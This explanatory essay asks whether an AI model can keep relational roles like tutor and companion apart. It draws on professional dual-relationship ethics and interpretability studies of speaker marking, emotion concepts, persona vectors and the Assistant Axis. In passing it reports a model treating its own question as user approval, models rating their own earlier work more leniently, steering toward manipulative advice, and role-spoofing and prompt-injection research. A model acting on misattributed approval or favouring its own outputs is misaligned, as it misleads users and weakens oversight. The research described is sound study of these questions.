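# Can one AI model keep many relational roles separate?

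## Dual relationships and the claim that AI avoids them

In a dual relationship, which psychologists also call a "multiple relationship", one person holds two roles toward another. For example, a therapist may also be the client's business partner, or a professor may treat a student in psychotherapy and then mark her exam. Most of the helping professions restrict dual relationships because the second role can distort how a professional performs the first, and can give the professional power over someone who came for help.

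AI systems routinely combine roles. The same chatbot may coach a student through algebra in the afternoon and console her about a break-up at night. According to *AROMA* (2026), a study of AI support for mental well-being, people now address these systems as therapist, coach, friend and informant all at once. One could argue that this is harmless because a role is only an instruction to the model, and the model has no interests or feelings to carry from one role into the next. Whether this argument works depends on what goes wrong when humans combine roles.

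### Why professions restrict dual relationships

The best-known rule is standard 3.05 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which the psychologist Ken Pope reprints alongside other professions' rules in *Dual Relationships, Multiple Relationships, & Boundary Decisions*. A psychologist enters a multiple relationship by taking a second role with a client, having a relationship with someone close to the client, or promising to do either later. The psychologist must refrain if the relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or if it otherwise risks exploiting or harming the client. Under the code, multiple relationships that could not reasonably be expected to have these effects "are not unethical".

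The rule therefore judges dual roles by their foreseeable effects and permits many of them. The other codes in Pope's collection mostly follow the same pattern. The Canadian Psychological Association accepts that dual relationships may be inevitable in rural, indigenous or immigrant communities, and that they can make the work more useful. British counsellors must avoid them when the risk of harm outweighs the benefit. Outright bans apply to particular combinations of roles. American family therapists, for example, may not treat their current students or supervisees.

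Standard 3.05 addresses two worries. The first is that a second role may impair the professional's judgement, even when everyone means well. The second is that the professional could exploit the client, who trusts and depends on them. An argument that resolves the first worry may not resolve the second, which matters when the professional is a product that a company sells.

The association is revising its code. A draft from December 2024, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps the same test but widens its scope to "multiple roles", which it defines by duties and obligations that differ and sometimes conflict. The definition does not mention feelings or private interests. The revision was still unfinished in the summer of 2026; the association's convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, lists an August session on the "current draft".

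To find out how widely clinicians share this caution, Borys and Pope (1989), in *Dual Relationships between Therapist & Client*, sent a survey to 4,800 members of three American organisations, for psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers. They drew 800 men and 800 women at random from each membership directory. A random half were asked how ethical each of a list of behaviours was. The other half were asked what share of their own clients they had done these things with, so that stating their principles could not influence how they reported their conduct. The return rate was 49%, and 2,133 of those who replied were active clinicians. The table gives their answers on five dual roles, in percent.

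| Behaviour | "Never ethical" | "Ethical under rare conditions" | Had done it with no client, or had no opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy for a current employee | 57.9 | 26.2 | 87.5 |
| Employing a client | 49.9 | 29.5 | 91.2 |
| Therapy for a current student or supervisee | 44.4 | 31.0 | 88.9 |
| Letting a client take one's class for a grade | 39.0 | 28.0 | 95.2 |
| Therapy for a relative, friend or lover of a current client | 12.6 | 21.4 | 38.0 |

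Disapproval is common but varies widely, and it is weaker where double roles are hard to avoid. Clinicians who lived and worked in the same small town rated dual professional roles as more ethical than other clinicians did (5.86 against 5.20 on an index running from 0 to 13.10). The last column overstates restraint because the lowest answer on the form combined "no clients" with "no opportunity". A therapist who teaches no classes, for example, cannot let a client enrol in one. Half of those who received a form did not return it.

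A larger limit is that the survey covers only opinion and self-reported conduct, so it cannot show whether a therapist who grades a client grades her wrongly. Testing that requires an experiment that varies the role and keeps the case fixed. The best-known one comes from the courts, where each side may hire its own psychologist to assess an offender. The hired expert owes the court an impartial opinion but works for one party. Patterns in real cases show partisan experts, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that such field data cannot reveal the reason. Lawyers look for experts who already lean their way, a selection effect that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

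Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to get round this. They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop on risk assessment in exchange for some paid consulting. Weeks later the experts returned, met a real attorney and scored offenders' files, some believing they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. All 108 scored the same files (four, according to the news release *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*). Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The effects ranged up to d = 0.85, where d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution-side score at that effect size is higher than about 80% of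 the defence-side scores. Not every expert showed the bias, and it was clearer on the less standardised of the two scoring instruments.

A newer experiment gave more mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's statement in an abuse case on behalf of the defence, the accessory prosecution (a party that joins the public prosecutor) or the court. The role they were assigned made no significant difference to how credible they rated the statement, but it did change which evidence they stressed. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on points that undermined the child's account. Half of the participants used a structured method for weighing rival explanations, which did not remove this difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier series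 of experiments with conflicting results. Letters from the hiring side swayed mock experts in one series, but similar letters did not in the other.

Their result also bears on machines. The participants were recruited online and earned a voucher of five or seven euros, and the amount did not depend on their side. They had no career or history tied to the defence, yet a short assignment was enough to shift their attention. Perhaps they felt some team loyalty. Otzipka and Volbert list that as one of three mechanisms, along with financial dependence and a kind of tunnel vision that favours evidence for one's own side. But tunnel vision, at least, does not obviously need a stake in the outcome.

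### The argument that AI is exempt

The optimistic case can take the form of three premises and a conclusion.

1. When a human's second role biases the first, the cause is something that lasts from one role to the other: an interest, a feeling or a memory.
2. Text sets a model's role.
3. New text replaces the old role completely.
4. So a model's roles do not interfere with one another.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its parts are familiar, but no named author has stated the whole argument, so it should not be attributed to the people who supply the parts.

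The first premise has the most respectable support. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) ask how the norms of human relationships (teacher and student, boss and employee, two friends) apply when one partner is an AI. They note that AI systems can work "without fatigue, partiality, or self-interest", and that an AI companion has no mood swings or "conflicting personal needs". They assume throughout that present systems have no conscious experience. A teacher may inflate a grade because they are tired and dread a scene, but a model doesn't feel tiredness or dread. Earp and colleagues do not advocate the conclusion, however, since they also warn of confused expectations and privacy risks when one system fills several roles.

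The argument has a logical gap. Lasting interests and feelings cause bias in humans, but a system without them could still be biased unless they are the *only* possible cause. The mock experts are some evidence that they are not. The roles themselves are also evidence, because their requirements can conflict. *Beyond Chat* (2025), a framework for AI systems that support people, includes the case of a companion that also coaches. Too much encouragement may hide the user's errors, while strict correction may damage her trust. This conflict would arise for any person or system that held both roles. *AROMA* says more generally that language models do not experience role conflict as stress, but that their instructions and circumstances can still place conflicting expectations on them.

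Exploitation is the second concern in standard 3.05. A model may have nothing to gain from its user, but the company behind it usually does. Earp and colleagues call such relationships "layered" and compare them to a patient's dealings with a doctor who is paid by an insurer. The company decides how friendly or flirtatious the system is, and earns more if people keep coming back. Its interests can therefore affect the user through the product's design, as a human professional's own interests could affect a client. Premises 1 to 3 do not address this. Experiments on models can test only the narrower claim that one role does not affect the model's behaviour in another, which depends on premises 2 and 3.

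### What sets a model's role

Those premises are about how language models work. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, usually a word or part of a word. Software picks one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

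The *weights* are the numbers in this function, which the model learned in training. They are the same whatever role the model has. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of examples, and it changes the weights. The *context* is all the text the model processes to produce its next words: instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or saved notes the software has inserted. A company that wants its chatbot to be a tutor normally says so in the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context. *Activations* are the temporary values the model computes as it processes the context. An instruction to be a tutor changes the activations but not the weights.

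Three things that go by the name of "role" are easy to confuse:

- A *relational role* is the social part the model plays toward the user, such as tutor, adviser or companion.
- A *message role* is a label in the chat transcript which marks a piece of text as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. The model's replies carry the assistant label whether it is teaching fractions or comforting a widow.
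- A *persona* is a character, with its traits and manner. One tutor can be brisk and another jolly while the relational role stays the same. The helpful character that a trained chat model shows when nobody has asked for anything else is its default Assistant persona.

Premise 2 is roughly right but incomplete. In ordinary use, text in the context selects the role, but it acts on weights that training has already shaped, so the same system prompt can produce different tutors from different models. The text also does not have to be a deliberate instruction. *AROMA* includes cases in which repeated conversation led a system into a romantic role that nobody had prescribed.

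Premise 3 covers two situations that behave differently. In the first, a user closes one chat and opens another with a new system prompt and no saved notes. The old role's text is no longer in the context, the activations that depended on it are gone, and the weights never changed. "Replaces completely" is accurate here. No human can do this; a therapist, for example, cannot erase her memory of what a student told her last week before she walks into the examination room.

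Suppose instead that the user stays in the same chat and types, "Thanks, I feel better. Could you grade my essay?" Even if the software swaps in a new system prompt, the hour of comforting remains in the context, and the model processes it along with everything else as it generates each word of the grade. Testing is needed to find out whether the model disregards the earlier conversation, because the wording of the new instruction cannot settle that.

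Even a fresh chat can carry traces of an earlier role, because many chatbots save notes about a user and insert them as text into later contexts. And if a company fine-tunes a model to be a warmer companion, a tutor that uses the same model also runs on the altered weights, even for users who have never used the companion. Premise 3 concerns only text, so it doesn't apply to this change in the weights.

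### A test for separation

An effect of one role on behaviour in another, where it should make no difference, is *leakage*. To look for it one needs a statement of what its absence would be. Let *r* be a role instruction, *x* a request, *o* an exposure to another role, and *y* the model's reply. Separation holds if

p(y | r, x, o) = p(y | r, x), wherever o should be irrelevant.

The right-hand side is the probability of each possible reply when the model has only the role instruction and the request. The left-hand side is the probability of each reply when the model has also had the exposure, such as an earlier stretch of conversation in a different role or a note saved from one. The equation compares probabilities because a model can answer the same request differently each time. A difference between two replies therefore doesn't show that the exposure had an effect, and testing for one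 requires sampling many replies.

Exposure through training needs a small change of notation. Fine-tuning replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′, which changes the function p itself and adds nothing to the context. The comparison is then between p_θ(y | r, x) and p_θ′(y | r, x), two versions of the model given identical text.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A student asks a tutor model to grade an essay out of 20 against a fixed marking scheme. Testers run the request 100 times in a fresh chat, 100 times at the end of an hour-long chat in which the model comforted the student about her parents' divorce, and 100 times after an hour of algebra tutoring. They include the algebra chat because any long conversation might alter the grading, and they want to know how much of a change is due to the comforting.

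| Grade | Fresh chat | After an hour of algebra | After an hour of comforting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 runs | 20 runs | 5 runs |
| 13 | 50 runs | 45 runs | 20 runs |
| 14 | 30 runs | 30 runs | 35 runs |
| 15 | 0 runs | 5 runs | 40 runs |
| Average | 13.1 | 13.2 | 14.1 |

All 300 runs use the same essay and marking scheme, and the divorce has no bearing on the essay's quality, so the grades in the last column should match those in the first. Instead, the average is a full point higher, and 45 of the 100 grades would have to change to turn one column into the other. The gap of 0.1 between the fresh chat and the algebra chat is about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size, so the length of the chat explains little of the rise. The comforting is the likely cause. In this imaginary case, the tutor and companion roles are not separate.

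The definition requires the whole distribution of grades to match because an average can hide leakage. If comforting made the model too kind to half the essays and too harsh on the other half, the mean could stay the same while the distribution changed. A real test would also need many essays, since a model might change its grade for a borderline essay but not for a clear one. The test doesn't measure whether 13.1 was the right grade, so a tutor that overrates every essay by three points in every chat would pass.

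The clause "wherever o should be irrelevant" requires a judgement that no measurement can supply, and the tester has to make it separately for each part of a reply. If a student had just spent an hour in tears, a decent human tutor would probably give the same grade but word the criticism more gently. If the model does the same, its comments will differ from those in the fresh chat, and few people would object. So the tester has to decide in advance that the grade must not change but the tone may.

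### Carry-over worth keeping

Complete separation is therefore the wrong goal, and for some behaviour it would be dangerous. Suppose that during the hour of comforting the student says she has been thinking of killing herself, and then asks for her grade. A tutor that replied exactly as it would have in a fresh chat would satisfy the equation, but *o* is relevant here and the model ought to take it into account. Psychologists' duty of confidentiality has a similar exception. Where the law permits, they may disclose what a client has told them, without the client's consent, to protect the client or someone else from harm.

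Honesty is a slightly different case. People want a model to be truthful both as a tutor and as a companion, but the equation allows the two roles to share that standard without conversations in one influencing the other. The draft revision of the psychologists' code has this structure. Six of its ten groups of standards, including competence, informed consent and confidentiality, apply to every psychologist in any activity, while the other four apply only to particular work such as teaching or testing. Earp and colleagues similarly argue that designers should build ethical limits into AI systems in subordinate roles, so that an assistant refuses some orders no matter who gives them.

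Companies want what a model learns in one role to carry over to others, because they cannot train it on every role that users will invent. A company trains a model to refuse to help with a poisoning in some settings and relies on it to refuse in others, including when a user asks it to play an obliging chemist. If the weights kept roles completely separate, the model would refuse only in the roles where it was trained to. Bad habits could also carry over.

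Some cases are hard even for people to sort. The student might mention, while the model is comforting her, that a friend wrote half of the essay. A human tutor who learned this as a confidant would face the conflict that makes professions wary of dual roles, having to either betray her confidence or neglect a tutor's duty. A model that grades the essay as if it had never heard this has kept its roles separate, but whether it has done its job as a tutor depends on what the school, the student and the company think a tutor is for.

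## How a model marks who is speaking

A chat window shows messages in separate bubbles, but the model receives them as one stream of text, in which short tags mark the message role of each part. The pattern of tags is called the model's chat template. Any persona goes in the system message with the other instructions, according to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026).

There is no tag for "tutor" or "companion". A sentence in the stream, such as "You are a patient maths tutor", usually sets the relational role, so keeping roles apart depends partly on tracking whose words are whose. Suppose the transcript of the student's evening contains the sentence "This essay deserves a 15." If she wrote it, the tutor should treat it as a hope. If the model wrote it while comforting her, it is the model's earlier opinion, given in another role. If it is in the system message, it might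 be the school's decision. Because the wording is the same in all three cases, the tag may be the only way to tell them apart.

Chatbots sometimes mix up speakers. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, collected cases from users of Anthropic's model Claude. In one, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and then treated its own question as the user's approval. Dwyer blamed the surrounding software for mislabeling messages, but people reported similar mistakes with other interfaces and models, and some noticed them mostly in very long conversations. These anecdotes can't show whether the software wrote the wrong label or the model misread a correct one.

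A model could work out who is speaking from the tags or from the text itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) calls these structure-based and content-based tracking. In content-based tracking, for instance, a model could infer that a short instruction probably comes from a user. The two cues normally agree, so it is hard to tell which one a model relies on. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that when the cues disagree, a model's internal representations can follow how the text sounds more than how it is tagged. To measure the effect of the tags, an experimenter has to change them while keeping the words the same.

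### One text under three labels

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, from 14 developers. They used 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as an account of three entries on a ledger page. None contained "I" or "you", an instruction or any mention of a role. Each description appeared once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message, in three conversations that were otherwise the same, as far as each template allowed.

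The models had written none of these texts, so "the model's own message" here means a message that the transcript attributes to the model. A deployed chatbot also relies on the transcript as its record of what it wrote. The "self" in the title is likewise functional, and Li and colleagues leave aside whether models have experiences.

A model processes text in successive stages called layers. After each layer, every fragment of the text has a long list of numbers that represents it. For a fragment of a message in role *r*, Li and colleagues write this list as

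h(r) ≈ c + 1[r = A] · u + ε(r).

Here *c* is the part that comes from the content, which is the same under all three labels. The term 1[r = A] equals 1 when the message has the assistant label and 0 otherwise, so only assistant messages receive *u*, the *self-index*, an offset that marks a message as the model's own. The term ε(r) contains everything else, including any difference between user and system messages. If *u* is large compared with ε, the user and system versions of a text lie close together and the assistant version lies farther away.

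To check for this, Li and colleagues measured the distances D between the three versions and calculated

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2),

where A, U and S stand for assistant, user and system. Three equally spaced versions give a ratio of 1, and a small ratio means that the assistant version stands apart. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B the ratio was 0.26 after the first layer, so the user and system versions were about a quarter as far from each other as they were, on average, from the assistant version.

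A layer counted as carrying the self-index if the assistant version was the odd one out in at least 80% of 75 test texts. A model passed if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth met that threshold. Thirteen of the 25 models passed, including Qwen3.8-27B, which carried the self-index at all 64 layers. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture but did not pass.

### From a mark to an answer

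A mark in the activations matters only if later steps of the computation use it. Li and colleagues therefore asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The options were "you", the user and the system. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those messages than for user or system messages.

Seven models passed. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons in writing before it answers, chose "you" for 97% of its own messages and none of the others. But the threshold was low enough that EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed by choosing "you" for 17% of its own messages and 5% of the others.

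All seven models that recognised their own messages were among the thirteen with the self-index. If the self-index and recognition were unrelated, the probability of this would be C(13,7)/C(25,7) = 1,716/480,700, or about 0.004. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the models as independent, when five of them come from Alibaba and probably share much of their training. The other six models with the self-index did not recognise their own messages. GLM-4.6V-Flash had the self-index at every layer, but when it answered without reasoning, it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for its own messages and 0.54 for other people's.

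The pattern suggests that recognition depends on the mark, but a correlation across models can't establish that. So Li and colleagues edited the activations. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which a model's own message differed most from the same text as a user message. *Removal* gave the model's own message the user version's values along those directions and changed nothing else. *Installation* did the reverse to a user message. The table shows the results for six models, one of them in two modes. The last two columns give the share of the original gap between the two "you" rates that each edit closed.

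| Model | "You" for its own message | "You" for a user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
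| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

Removal worked in every model, reducing the rate of "you" to 7% or less. Installation was less consistent and barely worked on GLM-5.3-Flash. To check that the choice of directions mattered, Li and colleagues also replaced values along eight random directions. This did almost nothing to the Qwen and gpt-oss models, but in MiMo the random version of removal closed 36% of the gap, so the evidence for MiMo is weaker.

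An edit could also remove recognition by breaking the model. To test for that, Li and colleagues asked two questions that have nothing to do with the speaker, one about the last number in the message and one about the product of two unrelated two-digit numbers. Every model they edited answered at least 93% of these correctly, under every label tested and after every edit.

The equation offers an explanation. A later step reads a representation by taking a weighted sum of its numbers, with weights *w*. The self-index changes that sum by w · u. If w · u is close to zero, the step gets nearly the same value whoever wrote the message. Finding the last number apparently relies on steps like that, while naming the writer relies on steps for which w · u is large.

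The label changed the activations but barely affected the answers that should not depend on it, which is a small but real instance of separation. However, these questions have one right answer, and an irrelevant label could much more easily change the grade for a borderline essay.

The mark also depends on formatting. Some chat templates add something extra to the assistant's earlier messages, such as an empty block where reasoning would go, and all seven models that recognised their own messages use such templates. When Li and colleagues left out the empty block for Qwen3.8-27B in its mode without reasoning, the mark on the message text shrank from 64 layers to nine, and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning switched on, the model still recognised 63% of its own messages. Formatting isn't the whole explanation, because Google's Gemma-4-31B has no such extra and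 recognised its own messages in a second version of the test, where the message answered a user's request. Still, a developer who tidied up a template could weaken a model's ability to tell who said what without changing the weights.

### The number-guessing game

Users seldom ask a model who wrote a message, so asking is an odd test. Li and colleagues also devised a game in which the model has to act on who wrote a message without being asked. A system message explained that a "setter" thinks of a secret number and a "guesser" tries to find it. The next message stated that its writer was the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message had the assistant label, since the model was then the setter, and make a guess if it had the user label.

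Setter and guesser are roles that two parties take toward each other, so this game is the closest the study comes to a relational role. MiMo and EXAONE could not play because they acted as setter almost regardless of who had made the announcement. The other models perfectly distinguished the two cases in trial games, though gpt-oss-120b qualified under only one of two versions of the rules.

Removing the mark from gpt-oss-120b's own announcement turned the model from setter into guesser in every game. Adding it to the user's announcement raised the share of games in which gpt-oss-20b acted as setter by 56 percentage points under one version of the rules and 72 under the other. None of the 18 edits moved a model in the wrong direction, but five had no effect. For example, removing the mark never changed how Qwen3.8-27B played when it answered without reasoning. The edits left the role tag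 in place, so the model may have worked out its part in the game from that. The self-index therefore influences what some models do as well as what they answer about authorship, but it is probably not their only source of information about who is speaking.

### The limits of the mark

The self-index separates the model's words from everyone else's, but it does much less to separate the user from the system. This matters because a relational role is usually set in the system message, while the user's pleading comes in user messages. Li and colleagues compared the effect of changing the speaker label with the effect of changing one ordinary word, such as "hospital" to "school", in a sentence before the text. Changing the label from user to system moved the model's predictions of the next fragment only 1.2 to 2.9 times as far as changing the word did, depending on the group of models. In the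 models that recognised their own messages, changing the word moved the predictions just 8% as far as changing the label from user to assistant did.

The comparison shows only that the label by itself slightly affects how these models process neutral text. Because the test texts contained no instructions, it does not show that the models treat a system prompt like any remark from a user.

Li and colleagues did not test relational roles, and it is hard to see how the self-index could separate two of them, since the model's replies carry the assistant label in both. The index may help the model distinguish her opinion of the essay from its own, but it offers no obvious help in distinguishing what the model said as a companion from what it should now say as a tutor. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar continuity in the personas that a small model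 plays. These personas keep a core of internal features associated with the default Assistant persona, whereas characters in a story the model writes do not.

Attributing earlier words to the model could even encourage leakage, if models give those words extra weight. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports an experiment in which seven models were shown an argument against an answer they had given. On average, they changed their answer 7.1 percentage points more often when told they had produced the argument themselves in an earlier session than when it was presented anonymously. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate identical essays as less harmful when the essays appear to be their own work, and that the effect is larger when the essay is in a previous turn. A kind remark the model made about the student's essay while comforting her could therefore influence it more as her tutor than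 the same remark from a stranger. Neither experiment involved a change of relational role, so this is a guess.

### Whose feelings, whose traits

A companion has to track who wrote each message, and it also has to represent how the user feels separately from the tone its own reply should take. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters feeling that emotion, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a direction in activation space for each emotion, such as "sad" or "calm". Each direction represents the concept of an emotion, and they make no claim that the model feels anything.

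To find out how the model keeps two speakers apart, researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion at random, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. For every emotion, they then calculated four directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

The four directions formed two groups. The direction for the human's anger during the human's turn was very similar to the direction for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn, and the two directions for the other party's anger also resembled each other. The directions for the present speaker were almost at right angles to those for the other speaker, so the model can represent both speakers' emotions at once with little overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 thus separates the speakers by whose turn it is. Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant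 representation reserved for the user or the assistant, and the same arrangement appeared when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

In a simpler test, the researchers gave the model eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's, such as one from a user whose boss had fired him without warning after fifteen years. The emotion pattern at the end of the user's message had little in common with the pattern just before the reply began (a correlation of 0.11). The pattern just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotional tone better, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59 for the earlier pattern. The model had evidently prepared a response of its own rather than simply echoing the user.

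The optimistic argument from the previous section assumes that a model has no lasting feelings to carry between roles. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something like this by training a classifier to detect a character's emotion even when the character hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that triggered it most strongly had little emotional content, and Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data. They found no convincing sign of a persistent mood, although they could not rule one out.

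That gives the optimist some support, but earlier feelings can matter even if a model has no persistent mood. In another test, a user wrote that their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described the same anniversary party in the same words. The model's later layers represented the party differently depending on which came first, and the difference was especially clear just before the reply. A mechanism called attention lets a language model's computation at each point draw on all the earlier text, so an hour of comforting someone can influence a later grade whether or not any feeling persists.

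Personality traits follow a similar pattern. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight fictional characters, each with a trait such as patience or ambition. A classifier could recover both the current character's trait and the previous character's from the activations at a single point in a description, using two largely independent sets of directions. The pattern held when the user and the model took turns describing characters. They found no fixed "user slot" or "assistant slot", and the result hardly changed when the speakers described themselves, though what the user said persisted slightly longer into later turns than what the assistant said.

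This may be compatible with the self-index, because the studies measured different things in different models. Li and colleagues looked for a mark of who wrote a message, while Bogdan and Lindsey looked for what the message said about someone. A model could mark every message with its source and still use the same format for everything the messages describe.

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested whether the model uses all the information it holds. In one test, they gave the model the list "Alice is funny. Bob is cool" and asked whether anyone in it was tall. They took activations from a version in which Alice was tall and copied them into this one. Copying them at the words about Alice pushed the model toward "yes". Copying them at the words about Bob, where Alice's trait should also be readable, had virtually no effect. So finding traces of the comforting in the model's activations while it grades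 the student's essay would not prove that the grade had changed, which would require comparing grades from many runs.

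## How personas are arranged inside a model

The self-index can't separate the student's tutor from her companion, so if anything inside the model does, it must be some other pattern in the activations. Researchers look for such patterns by having one model play different characters and comparing its activations across characters.

### Extracting a persona vector

A *persona vector* is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait or character. *Persona Vectors* (2025), an Anthropic paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, introduced the usual method for finding one, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it.

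Suppose the trait is sycophancy. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one telling the model under study to flatter the user and the other telling it not to. The model under study then answers questions under both. For each answer, the researchers take the activations at one layer and average them over every fragment of the answer, which leaves one long list of numbers per answer. The persona vector is

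v = (average over the flattering answers) − (average over the unflattering answers).

To see why the subtraction helps, suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first rising with flattery and the second with mathematical content. If the flattering answers average (8, 5) and the others average (2, 5), the difference is (6, 0). The mathematical content cancels because both sets contain the same amount, leaving only the flattery. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a trait can be spread over many of them.

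A difference between averages could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To find out, researchers add the vector to the activations while the model writes, a technique called *steering*:

h ← h + α · v.

Here *h* is the activation and α sets the strength; a negative α suppresses the trait. For an "evil" vector, the textbook describes slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggestions of manipulation and deception at 1.5, and extreme, eager harmfulness at 2.5. Researchers can also predict how strongly the trait will appear in a reply by measuring how far the activations point along the vector at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

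The result depends on what the researcher subtracts. Unlike sycophancy, a tutor has no obvious opposite, so studies of whole characters often use a broader baseline. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) subtracts the activations for the same questions with no persona in the prompt, so its vectors show how a character differs from the model's default. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) subtracts the average over all the personas in its collection. The same tutor can be far from the average character but very close to the default Assistant.

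### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to map hundreds of characters at once in three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model helped them list 275 roles, from tutor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. They chose 240 questions to draw different answers from different characters, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Each model gave 5 × 240 = 1,200 answers in every role, or 330,000 across all roles, plus 1,200 as its default Assistant.

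Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly (still calling itself an AI) or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that didn't play the role at all. For each role, they then averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial performances, so one role could produce two vectors. This left between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

After subtracting the average of all these vectors, they applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. These directions are called components. Between 4 and 19 of them accounted for 70% of the variance between roles, depending on the model. If every character differed from the rest in its own way, describing the collection would take hundreds. *Where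 is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on what in a language model might count as a mind, gives the figures as 4 for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama.

The 70% describes variation across the whole collection, which includes many characters like bards and ghosts. A component ranks high if the personas in that collection differ widely along it, so a difference between a tutor and a reviewer could matter a great deal to a student and still fall in the remaining 30%. The persona components also capture only part of what a model represents. In 18,777 replies to ordinary chat messages, they explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in the activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

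The first component was almost the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues scored each role by how closely its vector aligned with this component, and the scores correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. The later components were less similar across models. Gemma's third component, for instance, had almost nothing in common with the other two models' third components.

Lu and colleagues also examined a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. Gemma 2 27B was the only one of the three models with a public base version. They gave this version answers that the finished Gemma had written, rather than having it play the roles itself, and recorded its activations. The resulting components were nearly identical to those of the finished model. The base model therefore already distinguishes characters in text in much the same way,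 which suggests that much of the map comes from the text in its original training.

The default Assistant lies at one edge of the map. On a scale where the two most extreme roles on the first component mark 0 and 1, it was only 0.03 from one end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an *Assistant Axis*:

v_axis = h̄_assistant − h̄_roles,

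where h̄_assistant is the average activation when the model answers as its default self, and h̄_roles is the average of the vectors for fully played roles. This is a persona vector for the Assistant, with every other character as the baseline. To compare it with the first component, they used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. At the middle layer it was above 0.71 in each model.

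The axis does not depend much on exactly how it is computed. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.83 between the published axis and a simpler vector that contrasts the Assistant with five roles from the opposite end of the axis. Language makes more of a difference. In languages with little training text, the Assistant's vector was about half as long as in languages with plenty (8.85 against 17.47), so the default persona may stand out less from other characters.

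### Where tutors and reviewers lie

The table shows the five roles closest to each end of the first component.

| Model | Assistant end | Far end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic |
| Qwen 3 32B | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor |
| Llama 3.3 70B | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard |

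The roles that help and the roles that judge are at the same end of this component. If Llama switched from tutoring the student to reviewing her work, it would barely move along the component, although a human professional might need to take some care in combining the two roles.

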